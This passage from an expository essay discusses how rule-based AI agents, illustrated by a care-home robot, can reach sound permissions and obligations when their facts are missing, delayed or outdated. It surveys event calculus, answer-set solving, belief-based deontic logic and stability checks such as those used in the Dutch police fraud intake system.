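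Subjectivists avoid the problem more simply. They reject both conditionals and accept only weaker ones, in which the duty to block a shaft depends on the rescuers knowing that the miners are in it. A logic program makes the same substitution, whether or not its designer intends it. The privacy rule is "if the room is private, the robot must stay out", but the computer can apply it only when it can derive `private`.

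### What hindsight changes

*The Case of the Miners* (Andrić 2013) compares verdicts before and after the facts come out. Oedipus killed a man and married a woman while trying, on the best evidence he had, to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother. When he learns who they were, he judges that his acts only seemed right and were wrong. By contrast, if the rescuers in the miners case block shaft A on a guess and save all ten miners, they should still say afterwards that they ought not to have done it, because the risk was too great. If they block neither shaft and one miner drowns, they should still say that they acted rightly. Andrić allows that saving all ten would have been the best outcome, but denies that this makes it what the rescuers ought to have done. He leaves open why learning the facts changes the verdict on Oedipus but not on the rescuers.

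The robot could be in either position, depending on how strong the evidence from an empty fact base is. If the staff record every request for privacy at once, the lack of a recorded request is a good reason to think that the room isn't private. If a request does go unrecorded, the robot, like Oedipus, had good evidence for a false conclusion. But if the staff record requests only when they have time, the lack of a record is very weak evidence. Entering is then a gamble, like blocking a shaft on a guess, even if the resident turns out not to mind.

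Perspectivism doesn't excuse every act for which the program found no prohibition. For Kiesewetter, a person's available evidence is whatever they would take into account if they used their rational capacities properly, which goes beyond what they actually believe. If the door had a "do not disturb" sign that the robot's camera could have read, the permission was a mistake on the information-relative view too.

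### Norms that mention beliefs

A designer can also write the agent's information into the norms. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, combine a logic of obligation with a logic of belief, so that a norm can depend on what an agent believes or considers possible. Their example is an autonomous car that should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, unless there is a cyclist on that side. A rule that forbids moving right if the car believes there is a cyclist does nothing when the car has no idea. A rule that forbids it if the car cannot rule out a cyclist does apply. The contrast resembles the one between `forbidden(right) :- cyclist.` and `forbidden(right) :- not -cyclist.`

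The car chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violated norms. In the first version of the example, the norms refer to the facts. Failing to move right for an emergency vehicle violates a norm of weight 1, and moving right when a cyclist is there violates a norm of weight 2. The car correctly believes that an emergency vehicle is coming but has no belief about a cyclist.

| Decision | Cost with no cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Worst case compatible with the car's beliefs |
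|---|---|---|---|
| move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Objective optimisation uses the column that matches the real situation, so the car should move right if there is no cyclist. Subjective optimisation uses the last column, so the car should not move right, whether or not there is a cyclist. If the road was in fact clear, the car that stayed where it was broke a norm it could have obeyed without any downside, although it made the best decision by its own standard.

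Engesser and Ciabattoni use the worst case because the best case would be unrealistic and an average would assume that all possibilities are equally likely. In the miners case, this rule gives the correct answer, which is to block neither shaft. But it would give the same answer if the miners were almost certainly in shaft A, even though one miner would then certainly die to avoid a tiny risk of ten deaths.

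In the second version, the norms refer to the car's beliefs. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and does not consider a cyclist possible, but must not move right if it does consider a cyclist possible. Each violation carries a penalty of 1. When there is no cyclist on the road and the car has no belief about one, the penalty is 1 for moving right and 0 for not moving right, on both the objective and subjective counts.

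Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two counts agree for every decision under two conditions, provided that each available decision is consistent with the facts:

- Locality: the condition of every norm refers only to the agent's own beliefs. The agent also has a definite belief about whether each norm exists, and about whether what it requires or forbids is the case, except where these are its own decisions.
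- Truthfulness: every belief the agent has about matters outside its control is correct.

Truthfulness rules out false beliefs but allows missing ones, so the car needs no belief about the cyclist. For local problems, existing software for MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem, can find the subjectively best decision. Engesser and Ciabattoni have proved that the translation into MaxSAT works but have not yet implemented it.

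Belief-based norms make the agent's duties easier to follow, but the agent can then cause harm through a false belief without violating them. Suppose the car wrongly believes there is no cyclist. This breaks the truthfulness condition, but the two counts still agree in the example. The car must move right, does so, and hits a cyclist without a violation on either count. If the care home rewrote its privacy rule in this way, an intrusion caused by a false belief would no longer be a violation. The resident would still have lost some privacy, so the home would need a second, fact-based rule to decide when it owes an apology.

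### Laws that reach back

So far, only the facts or the information about them have changed. The rules can change too, and lawyers distinguish two ways of removing a norm. Annulment removes it *ex tunc* ("from then"), along with all its effects, whenever they arose. Abrogation usually removes it *ex nunc* ("from now"), leaving its earlier effects in place. In their two-part 2008 paper *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo try to express both in defeasible logic.

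In their example, a 2006 norm counts anyone with an annual income below 5,000 euros as needy, and another norm gives needy people a free council house. In 2007 the legislature removes the first norm, lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros and makes needy people eligible for medical aid. If the removal is an annulment, someone who earns 4,000 euros loses the right to the house. If it is an abrogation, jurists may argue that the person keeps that right but no longer counts as needy, and so can't claim medical aid.

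The distinction is not always sharp. An Italian court may suspend a trial to ask the constitutional court whether a norm is legitimate. If the constitutional court strikes the norm down, its decision comes after the events of the case but may still affect that case.

Governatori and Rotolo first tried methods from belief revision, which remove conclusions from a theory, and found them unsuitable. Suppose that a rule imposes the top tax rate on high incomes, and that Nino has a high income. One method rebuilds the rules from whatever conclusions remain. If it removes the conclusion that Nino's income is high, the remaining rule imposes the top rate on everybody, so a correction to the evidence has changed the law. *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (Rotolo 2010) is less negative. It concludes that, under some restrictions, revising the rules themselves can capture significant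 aspects of both kinds of removal.

The 2008 solution uses two timelines. One tracks successive versions of the law, and the other tracks what held at each past date according to a given version. A retroactive change leaves the old version intact and changes what held in the past only under the new one. In Governatori and Rotolo's tax example, a rule in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50 percent for 28 February, and an amendment of 15 February lowers it to 30 percent. An employee who passed the income threshold on 4 January faces a 50 percent rate if she files on 20 January, but 30 percent if she files after the amendment.

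Their formal example of annulment has four rules, written here with permissions from a care home in place of letters:

```
r1: daughter_consents    => may_check
r2: may_check, camera    => may_record
r3: may_record           => may_inform_doctor
r4: resident_consents    => may_inform_doctor
```

Both people have consented and there is a camera, so the robot may check on the resident at night, record its visits and inform the doctor. Then the authorities remove r1. If they abrogate it, the new version of the law contains r1 as a "void" rule that can produce no further effects, but conclusions from the old version can carry over. If they annul it, r1 becomes "empty", as if the new version had never contained it, and extra rules trace everything that depended on it. The permissions to check and to record then disappear, but the permission to inform the doctor remains because r4 supports it independently.

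Annulment is therefore the case in which a later change contradicts an authorisation. The robot's night visits were permitted under the old version of the law but not under the new one. This resembles the late discovery that the room had been private since 13:30, but a better sensor or a quicker nurse could have revealed that fact at 14:00, whereas no information about the law then in force would have revealed a prohibition that a court had not yet created. Even an objectivist, who judges the visits by all the facts, must first choose which version of the law to apply.

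## What should an agent do when its facts are old or incomplete?

A designer cannot protect the care robot from what a court may decide later, but can do something about a privacy request that reaches the fact base 35 minutes late. The right remedy depends on what went wrong, and there are three possibilities:

- Nobody sensed the fact. The resident closed the door to be alone, but the door has no sensor.
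- Somebody sensed it, but it has not arrived. The nurse typed the request into a tablet that has lost its connection.
- The fact arrived and has since ceased to hold. The resident has opened the door again, but `private` is still in the fact base.

A fact that nobody sensed and a fact stuck on a disconnected tablet are both missing from the fact base, so they affect the verdict in the same way. Waiting helps only when the fact is on the tablet, because the robot can get it once the tablet reconnects. The table shows what happens when one fact is wrong and the others are right.

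| Fact | It holds but is missing | It has ceased to hold but is still there |
|---|---|---|
| `private` | the robot may enter a private room | the robot must stay out of a room it could enter |
| `emergency`, in a private room | it must stay out although the resident needs help | it must enter although the emergency is over |
| `responder_present`, in an emergency | it must enter although a nurse is already there | it need not enter although the nurse has left |

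Deleting old facts as a precaution doesn't solve the problem, because negation as failure treats a deleted fact as false. Deleting `private` too early gives the robot a permission it shouldn't have, and deleting `emergency` too early keeps it away from someone lying on the floor.

### Why old facts persist

The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a set of rules for working out what holds at a given time from a record of events. Some events start a condition and others end it. For example, closing the bedroom door starts `private` and opening it ends `private`. In simplified form, the central rules are:

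```
holds(F, T) :- happens(E, T0), initiates(E, F), T0 < T,
               not ended(F, T0, T).
ended(F, T0, T) :- happens(E, T1), terminates(E, F),
                   T0 < T1, T1 < T.
```

A condition F holds at time T if some earlier event started it and no recorded event ended it in between. This saves the programmer from listing everything that each event leaves unchanged. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014), which describes a general model of a software agent, uses `not` in its event calculus rules to make conditions persist in this way.

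The robot's program therefore uses negation as failure in two ways. It lets the robot in when it cannot derive a prohibition, and it keeps an old fact in force when it cannot derive that the fact has ended. If a fall alarm starts an emergency and the all-clear never arrives, `emergency` holds for as long as the system runs.

Explicit negation can go out of date in the same way. *Knowledge-Assisted Reasoning of Model-Augmented System Requirements with Event Calculus* (Hall, Varanasi and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard axioms, which include a counterpart to the rule above. Once an event has ended a condition, its explicit negation holds until a recorded event starts the condition again. If the resident opens the door at 9:00 and closes it at noon, but nobody records the closing, the program still derives `-private` in the evening.

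### An all-clear that arrives late

*Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus* (Artikis, Sergot and Paliouras, 2015) describes the run-time event calculus (RTEC), a version for live data designed for sensor reports that may arrive late or be corrected or withdrawn later. RTEC computes its results at regular query times, using only events that happened within a certain period before the query, called the window. At each query it discards its earlier results for that period and computes them again. A late report therefore has the same effect as a punctual one if the event it describes falls within the window.

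Suppose the care robot's system runs a query every five minutes with a ten-minute window. A fall sensor goes off in a private room at 14:01. A nurse checks on the resident by video call, finds that the resident is fine, and sends an all-clear at 14:06, but a slow network delays the message.

| All-clear arrives | Next query | Window starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:08 | 14:10 | 14:00 | the emergency ended at 14:06 |
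| 14:12 | 14:15 | 14:05 | the emergency ended at 14:06 |
| 14:17 | 14:20 | 14:10 | the emergency continues |

If the all-clear arrives at 14:12, the robot's obligation to enter lasts until 14:15, although the room has been private again since 14:06. The query at 14:15 corrects the record, including what held at 14:10, but it can't undo a visit the robot has already made.

The result in the last row is worse. RTEC discards the all-clear because it happened before the window began, but keeps the start of the emergency because no earlier query found an end to it. Later queries won't find one either, so a message that arrived eleven minutes late leaves the emergency in force indefinitely. Artikis and colleagues acknowledge that the window can lose information, and that a longer one loses less but takes more computation.

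The longer window looks practical for a care home. Artikis and colleagues tested RTEC on surveillance data with about 1,800 events per second, and it kept up in real time even when the window held 192,000 events. A building whose sensors report one event per second would take more than two days to produce that many. The system should also alert a member of staff whenever it discards an event that would have ended a condition.

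The pattern of delays also matters. *Online Event Recognition from Moving Vehicles* (2019) describes experiments with RTEC that artificially delayed 5, 10 or 20 percent of events, with every event equally likely to be late. But in a care home, a broken router would delay every report from one corridor, perhaps including both the alarm and the nurse's arrival.

RTEC can report a result immediately or wait until no late event could change it. If it waits, its results cover only conditions that ended before the next window begins. An ethics program could use these results to log what happened, but the robot can't use them to determine whether there is an emergency now.

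Another option is to let a condition lapse by itself. *Efficient Temporal Datalog Materialisation for Composite Event Recognition* (2026) uses a version of the event calculus in which events can have delayed effects, so an alarm could start an emergency and also end it 20 minutes later. After a lapse, the program should treat the condition as unknown and send someone to check. RTEC can represent the unknown state because ending "private is true" does not automatically start "private is false".

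### Deriving the verdict again before acting

An agent can reduce the risk from old facts by collecting new ones and deriving its verdict again just before it acts. Suppose that facts prohibiting entry arise at random, once an hour on average, and that the system senses and delivers them at once. The probability that at least one has arisen in the t seconds since the last check is 1 − e^(−t/3600), which is about 1.7 percent for a permission 60 seconds old and about 0.3 percent for one 10 seconds old. A robot that enters 100 rooms a day would intrude once or twice a day with minute-old permissions, and about twice a week with ten-second-old ones.

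An agent should judge how current a verdict is by the age of the facts behind it. If the latest camera image is a minute old, deriving the verdict from it again does not make the verdict more current.

With three rules, derivation takes almost no time. For a large program, it is wasteful to restart the solver whenever a fact changes, because the solver first has to replace the variables in the rules with the names of actual objects. Gebser, Kaminski and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-shot ASP solving with Clingo*, describe how the solver Clingo avoids this. It keeps the prepared program in memory, and other software switches selected atoms on and off:

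`#external private.`

This line declares `private` as such an atom. Its initial value is false, so a newly started robot may enter any bedroom until some software sets the atom to true. The software must also set atoms to false when they no longer hold. One of Gebser and colleagues' examples, a program for the board game Ricochet Robots, begins each round by setting the robots' old starting positions to false.

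They compared this multi-shot method with restarting on three sets of planning problems. It solved all 45 Towers of Hanoi puzzles within the limit of 50 minutes per puzzle, while restarting solved none. Of 38 Ricochet Robots problems, restarting solved 22 and the best multi-shot setting solved all of them. Peak memory use rose from 150 to 187 megabytes. These tests involved searching for increasingly long plans, so the savings are probably smaller when only one fact changes.

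Truth maintenance, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, also keeps the previous answer set. When a fact or rule arrives or expires, the system reconsiders only the atoms that the change could affect. Beck, Eiter and Folie (2017) built this into a system called *Ticker* and compared it with running Clingo from scratch on two network-management tasks. Clingo's total running time grew in proportion to the window size, while truth maintenance's stayed nearly constant.

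Artikis and colleagues had found the opposite for RTEC, where recomputing the whole window was simpler and faster than passing each late fact on to everything that depended on it. The two findings are compatible because passing changes on takes more computation when many conditions depend on one another and many reports are late, while recomputing takes more when the window is large.

Beck and colleagues warn that their truth maintenance method may give wrong results or never finish if the program contains constraints or odd loops. The care home's safeguard against contradictory orders is a constraint, so the designer would have to remove it and check for contradictions separately.

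Recomputing has a different problem when a program has several answer sets. Beck and colleagues illustrate it with a program of three atoms, a, b and c, in which each atom holds if neither of the other two does. The answer sets are {a}, {b} and {c}, and Clingo returned {a} first. When they added the rule `a :- not c.`, {a} was still an answer set, but Clingo returned {c} first. If a, b and c were three ways of dividing the night's work among robots, a harmless addition could make them all change jobs. An agent that acts on the first answer set it receives should check whether its current one is still valid before switching.

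### Watching for the facts that would cancel a permission

Facts can change during an act, after the system has checked them. To handle this, the system can store each permission with the conditions it depends on, and cancel the permission when one of them fails. When the fact base is empty, the robot's permission to enter depends on the absence of `private`. When the fact base is {`private`, `emergency`}, the permission depends on the presence of `emergency`, so the system has to watch for its deletion.

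Doyle's truth maintenance keeps records of this kind, listing what must be present and what must be absent for each conclusion. Planning programs use similar records called causal links, which connect the step that establishes a condition with the later step that needs it. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) explains that a planner checks whether any other step could come between these two and undo the condition. If so, the planner can move that step before or after the pair. The planner in the paper protects conditions only from its own actions, since it assumes that nothing else changes the world unnoticed. The care robot would also need to protect conditions from the actions of nurses and residents.

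Watching for changes takes little computation because the system only compares each change with a short list. But the list is valid only for the current fact base, so the system must rebuild it after every relevant change. It also needs a complete list to begin with, which is a separate problem in larger programs.

The system's main weakness is that it can only react to facts that arrive. If a door sensor is broken, it never reports `private`, so the permission remains. Designers can have each sensor send a regular signal that it is working, and add that signal to the list of facts the permission requires, so that the permission ends if the signal stops.

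### Assuming completeness only after checking

Golden and colleagues' planner controlled a software robot that managed files on a UNIX computer. The robot could not assume that a file didn't exist just because it had no record of the file. But some commands gave complete information. After listing a folder, the robot could conclude that the folder contained only the listed files.

The robot therefore keeps two databases, one of facts marked true or false and another of subjects on which its facts are complete. The second contains what Golden and colleagues call local closed-world information. The robot answers a question in up to three steps:

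1. If the first database contains the statement, return its truth value.
2. Otherwise, if the second database shows that the facts on this subject are complete, return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

An action can also make the robot's knowledge incomplete. If the robot knows the lengths of all files in a folder and then compresses one, it no longer knows them all. Moving in a file of unknown length has the same effect, but moving a file out leaves the robot's knowledge of the folder complete.

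The care robot could use the same idea by adding a condition to the usual closed-world rule:

`-private(R) :- checked(R), not private(R).`

The system adds `checked(R)` after the robot has looked at the door of room R and asked the staff about the room. Until then, the program derives neither `private(R)` nor `-private(R)`. The system must delete `checked(R)` when an event could make the information incomplete, such as a new resident moving in. Golden and colleagues' robot also attached expiry times to its records of completeness, because other users could change files without the robot detecting it.

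This caution need not make an agent slow. On 22 file-management problems, Golden and colleagues compared their robot with a version that lacked the second database and had to keep looking things up again:

| | With completeness records | Without |
|---|---|---|
| plans examined | 420 | 3,707 |
| steps executed | 55 | 724 |
| computing time | 109 s | 966 s |

Without the records, the robot also failed to finish eight of the problems within 100 seconds each. Maintaining the records added less than 15 percent to the computation for each plan. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas later gave a more general method in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*. They think most realistic robotics applications need to treat missing facts as unknown.

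### Requiring proof for grave acts

Entering a bedroom by mistake is embarrassing, but giving someone a second dose of heart medicine could kill them. Suppose that the care robot hands out evening medicines, and that nurses sometimes do so too. As at the railway crossing, two rules are possible:

```
permitted(give_dose) :- not dose_given.
permitted(give_dose) :- -dose_given.
```

With `not dose_given`, the robot may give a second dose if a nurse forgot to record the first or if her record has not arrived yet. With `-dose_given`, someone has to establish that the resident has not had the dose, for example by counting the tablets left in the box.

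The rule with explicit negation also protects against lost facts. Hall and colleagues, who work on aircraft systems, point out that faults can randomly reset onboard software. If the care robot restarts with an empty fact base, `not dose_given` succeeds, but the program cannot derive `-dose_given` until someone checks whether the dose was given.

Because explicit negation can go out of date, the rule should also limit the age of the check:

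`permitted(give_dose, T) :- counted_full(T0), T0 <= T, T - T0 <= 10.`

Here `counted_full(T0)` means all the evening's tablets were in the box at time T0, and times are in seconds. A nurse could still give the dose within those ten seconds, so for an act this serious it would be better to lock the box while the robot is using it.

The drawback is that the robot withholds the medicine whenever nobody can do the check, and a missed dose can be dangerous too. As with any cautious default, the robot should call a nurse when it refuses, so that someone knows.

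### Facts about the future

An agent that plans ahead also has to apply its rules to situations that have not happened yet. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, tested this in simulation with a robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The rules, written in defeasible deontic logic, forbid the centre cell unless a sign is green. If the sign is yellow, the robot must first take the cube to a check-in cell. The sign then turns green if the cube has not yet been in the centre. If it has, the sign turns red and the robot must stop.

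The robot sees the scene only through a camera. A world model, a neural network trained to predict the effects of actions, estimates what will follow from each possible push. Small models extract the cube's position from this prediction, and the system supplies the position to the rules as a fact. One version discards every push that it predicts will break a rule, and another ignores the rules. Each version made 400 runs.

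The rule-following robot kept every part of the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7 percent of runs, 5.9 times as often as the robot that ignored the rules. When the sign made the centre forbidden, the rule-following robot moved the cube there on 7.4 percent of the occasions when it could have, compared with 53.5 percent when the sign was green.

Most of the remaining violations came from wrong facts. When Waldner and colleagues gave the planner the cube's true positions, compliance rose to 93 percent. The predicted positions were off by 3.1 centimetres on average, about a quarter of a cell. In the worst 1 percent of cases, they were off by 19 centimetres or more, which is wider than a cell.

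A wrong prediction can affect the verdict in three ways:

- The model predicts that the cube will stop in a legal cell, so the system finds no violation and the robot makes the push. The cube ends up in the centre.
- The model predicts that the cube will enter the centre when it would not. The robot discards a legal push, and nobody can discover the mistake because the push never takes place.
- The system wrongly places the cube in the centre already. A rule about repairing violations then obliges the robot to move it out. Of the 129 times this duty arose, 68 were false alarms.

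In all three cases the reasoning is correct but the fact is false, so deriving the verdict again from the same prediction would not help. When the robot allowed for the error by treating the cube as 4 centimetres larger on each side, compliance rose to 88.7 percent and the robot reached its goal more often. This margin has much the same effect as requiring explicit negation, because the robot may make a push only if it predicts that the cube will stay clearly outside the centre.

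Deriving a verdict took 16.6 milliseconds, while planning took 12.5 seconds per action. If one prohibiting fact arises per hour on average, the chance that one arises during planning is about 0.35 percent, so a second check after planning is well worth the time it takes.

Waldner and colleagues also tested what happens when a permission ends during the act. In another 400 runs, they switched the sign to white at the third step and added a rule that the cube must return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 runs, and in 112 of these the robot had entered while the sign was green. Because the rules included a duty to leave a forbidden cell, the robot had moved the cube back to a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. The care robot's program has no such rule. If `private` arrives while the robot is in the bedroom, the program derives `forbidden(enter)`,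 which does not require a robot already inside to leave.

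## Can one know in advance which facts would reverse a verdict?

The care robot can detect a reversed verdict by deriving it again before acting. It can also look ahead and work out which of the facts it lacks would reverse the verdict if they arrived. If none would, the verdict is stable. (The term is unrelated to "stable model", the older name for an answer set.)

Let F be a fact base and V a vocabulary that lists every fact the system might ever receive. Under a fixed set of rules, a verdict is stable if it is the same for every consistent fact base F′ with F ⊆ F′ ⊆ V. Stability therefore depends on the choice of V. If `responder_present` were the only fact that could arrive, the robot's permission to enter would be stable from the start.

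### Eight fact bases

The care robot's three possible facts make eight fact bases, few enough to check by hand:

| Known facts | May it enter? | Reversed by | Must it enter? | Reversed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | `private` | no | `emergency` |
| `private` | no | `emergency` | no | `emergency` |
| `responder_present` | yes | `private` | no | nothing |
| `private`, `responder_present` | no | `emergency` | no | nothing |
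| `emergency` | yes | nothing | yes | `responder_present` |
| `private`, `emergency` | yes | nothing | yes | `responder_present` |
| `emergency`, `responder_present` | yes | nothing | no | nothing |
| all three | yes | nothing | no | nothing |

When the robot knows no facts about the situation, the permission is unstable because learning `private` would reverse it. Once the robot knows of an emergency, the permission is stable, but the obligation is not, because the robot may still learn that a nurse is already there.

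The prohibition is never stable, because an emergency would always lift it. To make it stable, the robot needs a way to record that there is no emergency. Suppose the vocabulary also includes the explicit negations `-private`, `-emergency` and `-responder_present`. No rule mentions them, but a fact base that contains `-emergency` cannot gain `emergency` and remain consistent. The prohibition is then stable when the fact base contains `private` and `-emergency`, and the permission is stable when it contains `-private`.

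### Explanations that survive new facts

Lawyers also care about stability, because the other side may produce new facts. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2022), in *Inference to the Stable Explanations*, introduced explanations that still support their conclusion whatever evidence turns up later. Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, expressed this idea through arguments built from chains of rules.

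In their account, a normative explanation of a conclusion is a minimal set of arguments that contains a justified argument for the conclusion and is enough to defend it. The explanation is stable if it remains one under every consistent addition to the facts. The vocabulary consists of the statements that appear as conditions in the rules, and their negations, except those that some rule draws a conclusion about.

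Their example extends the credit-licence rules:

```
s1:                                        => -credit_activity
s2: credit_licence                         => credit_activity
s3: acts_for_principal, principal_licence  => credit_activity
s4: banned                                 => -credit_activity
s5: insolvent                              => banned

s2 > s1,   s3 > s1,   s4 > s2,   s4 > s3
```

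The general prohibition (s1) and the exception for licence holders (s2) are unchanged. A second exception covers people who work for a licensed principal (s3). A ban overrides both exceptions (s4), and insolvency leads to a ban (s5).

Suppose someone has a licence but is insolvent. The insolvency explains why the person is banned, and this explanation is stable because no rule outranks s4. If the fact base contains only `credit_licence`, the licence explains why the person may engage in credit activities, but this explanation fails once `insolvent` is added. Adding `-insolvent` instead would make it stable.

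A verdict can stay the same when one of its explanations no longer applies. An insolvent person without a licence is subject to both the general prohibition and the ban. If the person obtains a licence, the general prohibition no longer explains the verdict, but the ban still does.

Di Florio and colleagues interpret every justified conclusion as an obligation. Taken literally, this would oblige licence holders to engage in credit activities, the same problem as with the U-turn sign. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues had avoided this problem by using permissive rules in a 2022 paper with the same main title.

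The 2022 paper also shows how easily people misjudge stability. For its seven-rule version of the example, it lists the licence alone as a stable basis for the permission. But new facts might show that the licence holder has a duty to pay and has not paid. Under the paper's own rules, this person is then insolvent and ought to be banned, which triggers a prohibition on credit activities. The licence does not outrank this prohibition, so the permission can no longer be proved.

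### Why checking can take so long

Leaving the check to a computer would be safer, but Di Florio and colleagues report that the problem is co-NP-complete. A single set of additional facts that defeats an explanation is enough to show that it is unstable, and a computer can verify such a counterexample quickly, but showing that an explanation is stable requires ruling out every possible counterexample. "Co-NP-complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other whose counterexamples can be verified quickly, and no known method is fast for every set of rules.

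The simplest method is to try every combination of missing facts, and each further fact doubles the number of combinations. At one millisecond per combination, 20 missing facts take about 17 minutes, 30 take 12 days and 40 take 35 years.

Di Florio and colleagues prove that a stable explanation must pass a test on the fact base that contains every possible fact, but an unstable verdict can pass this test too. For example, the care robot may enter when all three facts hold and when none do, but not when only `private` holds.

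For some programs, a single test can show whether a verdict is stable. This works if the program is stratified and, by the even-odd rule, each missing fact can either only add the verdict or only remove it. The test is to add all the facts that can only remove the verdict and none of the others. If the verdict still holds, it is stable. For the robot's permission, this means adding `private` alone. The test doesn't work with the care home's extra rule about keeping out of a responder's way, because `emergency` can then either add or remove the permission.

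The 2022 paper concludes that a system for determining someone's legal status by asking questions is not feasible in general without additional heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work in most cases. The Dutch police had been running such a system, with shortcuts, since 2019.

### Which question to ask next

The police system relies on stability to decide when to stop asking questions, and on a second notion, relevance, to decide what to ask. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, define both for a logic of ranked defeasible rules. They call the facts that might still be added queryables. A conclusion can have one of four statuses:

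- It is unsatisfiable if there is no argument for it.
- It is defended if an accepted argument supports it.
- It is out if accepted arguments defeat every argument for it.
- It is blocked if there is an argument for it that is neither accepted nor defeated by an accepted argument.

A conclusion is stable if it has the same status in every consistent extension of the fact base. A queryable is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of additions that would make the conclusion stable with a given status.

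One of their examples is about suspicious web shops. A shop is deceptive if its address is a misspelling of a popular shop's address, or if its prices are unrealistically low. An address that resembles a popular shop's address suggests a misspelling, while registration with a trustmark company is evidence against deception. Suppose investigators know only that the address is similar. The conclusion that the shop is deceptive is defended but unstable. There are two minimal ways to make it stable:

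- Establish that the shop is not registered and that the address is a misspelling.
- Establish that the shop is not registered and that the prices are too low.

All three facts are relevant, but only the missing registration appears in both sets, so investigators cannot conclude that there was deception without checking it. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) studies relevance and a stricter notion, strong relevance, for whole sets of arguments.

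When nothing is known, three minimal sets of facts would settle whether the care robot may enter. Either `emergency` or `-private` alone would make the permission stable, while `private` and `-emergency` together would make the prohibition stable. It is therefore worth asking about privacy and emergencies, but not responders. For the obligation to enter, it is worth asking about emergencies and responders, but not privacy.

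Knowing which questions are relevant is not enough to decide which to ask first. Suppose that half the rooms are private and that one in a hundred rooms of either kind has an emergency. If the robot asks about privacy first, it needs 1.5 questions on average to determine whether the action is permitted. If it asks about emergencies first, it needs 1.99. But asking about emergencies first would be better for a resident who has fallen.

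An agent should not always wait for a stable verdict before acting. In an emergency, the obligation to enter remains unstable until the robot knows whether a responder is there. The robot should go in anyway, because an unnecessary visit does far less harm than a delay.

### The fraud intake system

The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year, and many lack important information, such as whether the person paid. Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, describes the system that now takes in these complaints. It works as follows:

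1. A citizen describes what happened. The system extracts facts from the text, and the citizen corrects any mistakes.
2. The system checks whether seven conclusions about what to do next are stable. One is to accept the complaint, and another is to consult a human expert.
3. If any conclusion is unstable, the system lists the relevant questions and asks the one that ranks highest in an order set by police experts. It then repeats the check.
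4. When all seven are stable, the system gives its advice.

The system has 43 rules and 15 facts to ask about. Each fact can be true, false or unknown, which would allow 14,348,907 fact bases. The designers reduced this to 5,443,200 by recording which answers exclude each other. For example, someone who never ordered a package cannot have received a fake proof of delivery.

To avoid searching all of these, the system uses an approximation algorithm that Odekerken, Bex and colleagues (2022) describe in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry*. It labels each statement and rule with the statuses that may still be possible, and updates these labels step by step. In a test on 160,000 fact bases, it took 1.7 milliseconds on average.

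The algorithm is sound, so any conclusion it labels stable is stable, but it may miss some stable conclusions. In the 2025 tests on the police rules, it mislabelled 69 of 1,689 cases, about 4 percent. This is also the right kind of error for an ethics program, because it leads to an unnecessary question rather than misplaced confidence in a verdict.

The 2025 paper also presents an exact method that uses the answer-set solver Clingo. The table shows the average time it took to check every statement in a set of rules:

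| Number of statements | Approximation | Exact method | Exact method, ranked rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (police rules) | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| 1,000 (artificial) | 3.3 s | 0.1 s | 23.7 s |
| 2,500 (artificial) | 20.2 s | 0.4 s | 180.1 s |
| 5,000 (artificial) | 82.3 s | 1.0 s | solved 25 of 75 |

The exact method was faster than the approximation on the large sets, so the theoretical difficulty does not rule out exact checks in practice. However, the police rules are unranked and contain no loops. Rules that rank exceptions above prohibitions, as in the credit-licence example, take much longer to check with thousands of statements.

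Relevance is harder to compute than stability, because one has to find a set of added facts and then show that nothing further could change the conclusion. On the police rules, checking whether one fact was relevant took 0.2 seconds on average and 4.8 seconds at most. On artificial rule sets with 100 statements, the method solved only 46 of 75 problems within a limit of ten minutes per problem. The check is slowest when few facts are known, so an agent is likely to wait longest for its first questions.

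Stability and relevance can be easier to check when verdicts rest on precedents instead of rules. For example, the police may class a web shop as fraudulent because it looks at least as bad as one they already judged fraudulent. In *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* (2024), Odekerken shows that both take only polynomial time to compute if the possible values of each feature can be ranked from best to worst.

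People had used the fraud intake system more than 300,000 times by 2024. Police analysts, who typically decide independently of its advice, agreed with it on about 85 percent of submitted complaints. This figure measures the quality of the advice as a whole, including the rules and the citizens' answers, so it doesn't show how often the stability checks were right.

In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2023), edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, Odekerken describes a proof of concept for the police that comes closer to an ethics program. It is a to-do list of the actions a situation requires of officers, and it marks an action as preliminary if the answers to further questions could make it definite.

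### Where the guarantee fails

Facts outside a system's vocabulary can reverse even a stable verdict. Some disagreements between the fraud system and the analysts arose because the analysts had newer information. For instance, the police might have investigated a web shop after other complaints and found it fraudulent. The person making the complaint could not have known this, so questioning them would not have revealed it.

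The credit-licence example has a similar gap. A solvent person with a licence has a stable permission under Di Florio and colleagues' definition. If a regulator then bans this person for dishonesty, the fact `banned` would reverse the permission, but it is not in the vocabulary because rule s5 can derive it. The designer could close the gap by adding a fact such as `banned_by_regulator` and a rule that derives `banned` from it.

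New rules can also reverse a stable verdict. Under a rule that requires payment, no further fact could make a buyer who becomes suspicious and does not pay a victim of fraud. The fraud system's designers extended its rules to cover attempted fraud, so the police can now accept such a buyer's complaint as an attempt. In the care home, the robot's permission to enter in an emergency was stable under the original rules, but the extra rule ends it when a responder arrives. A designer therefore has to repeat the stability checks after every change to the rules.

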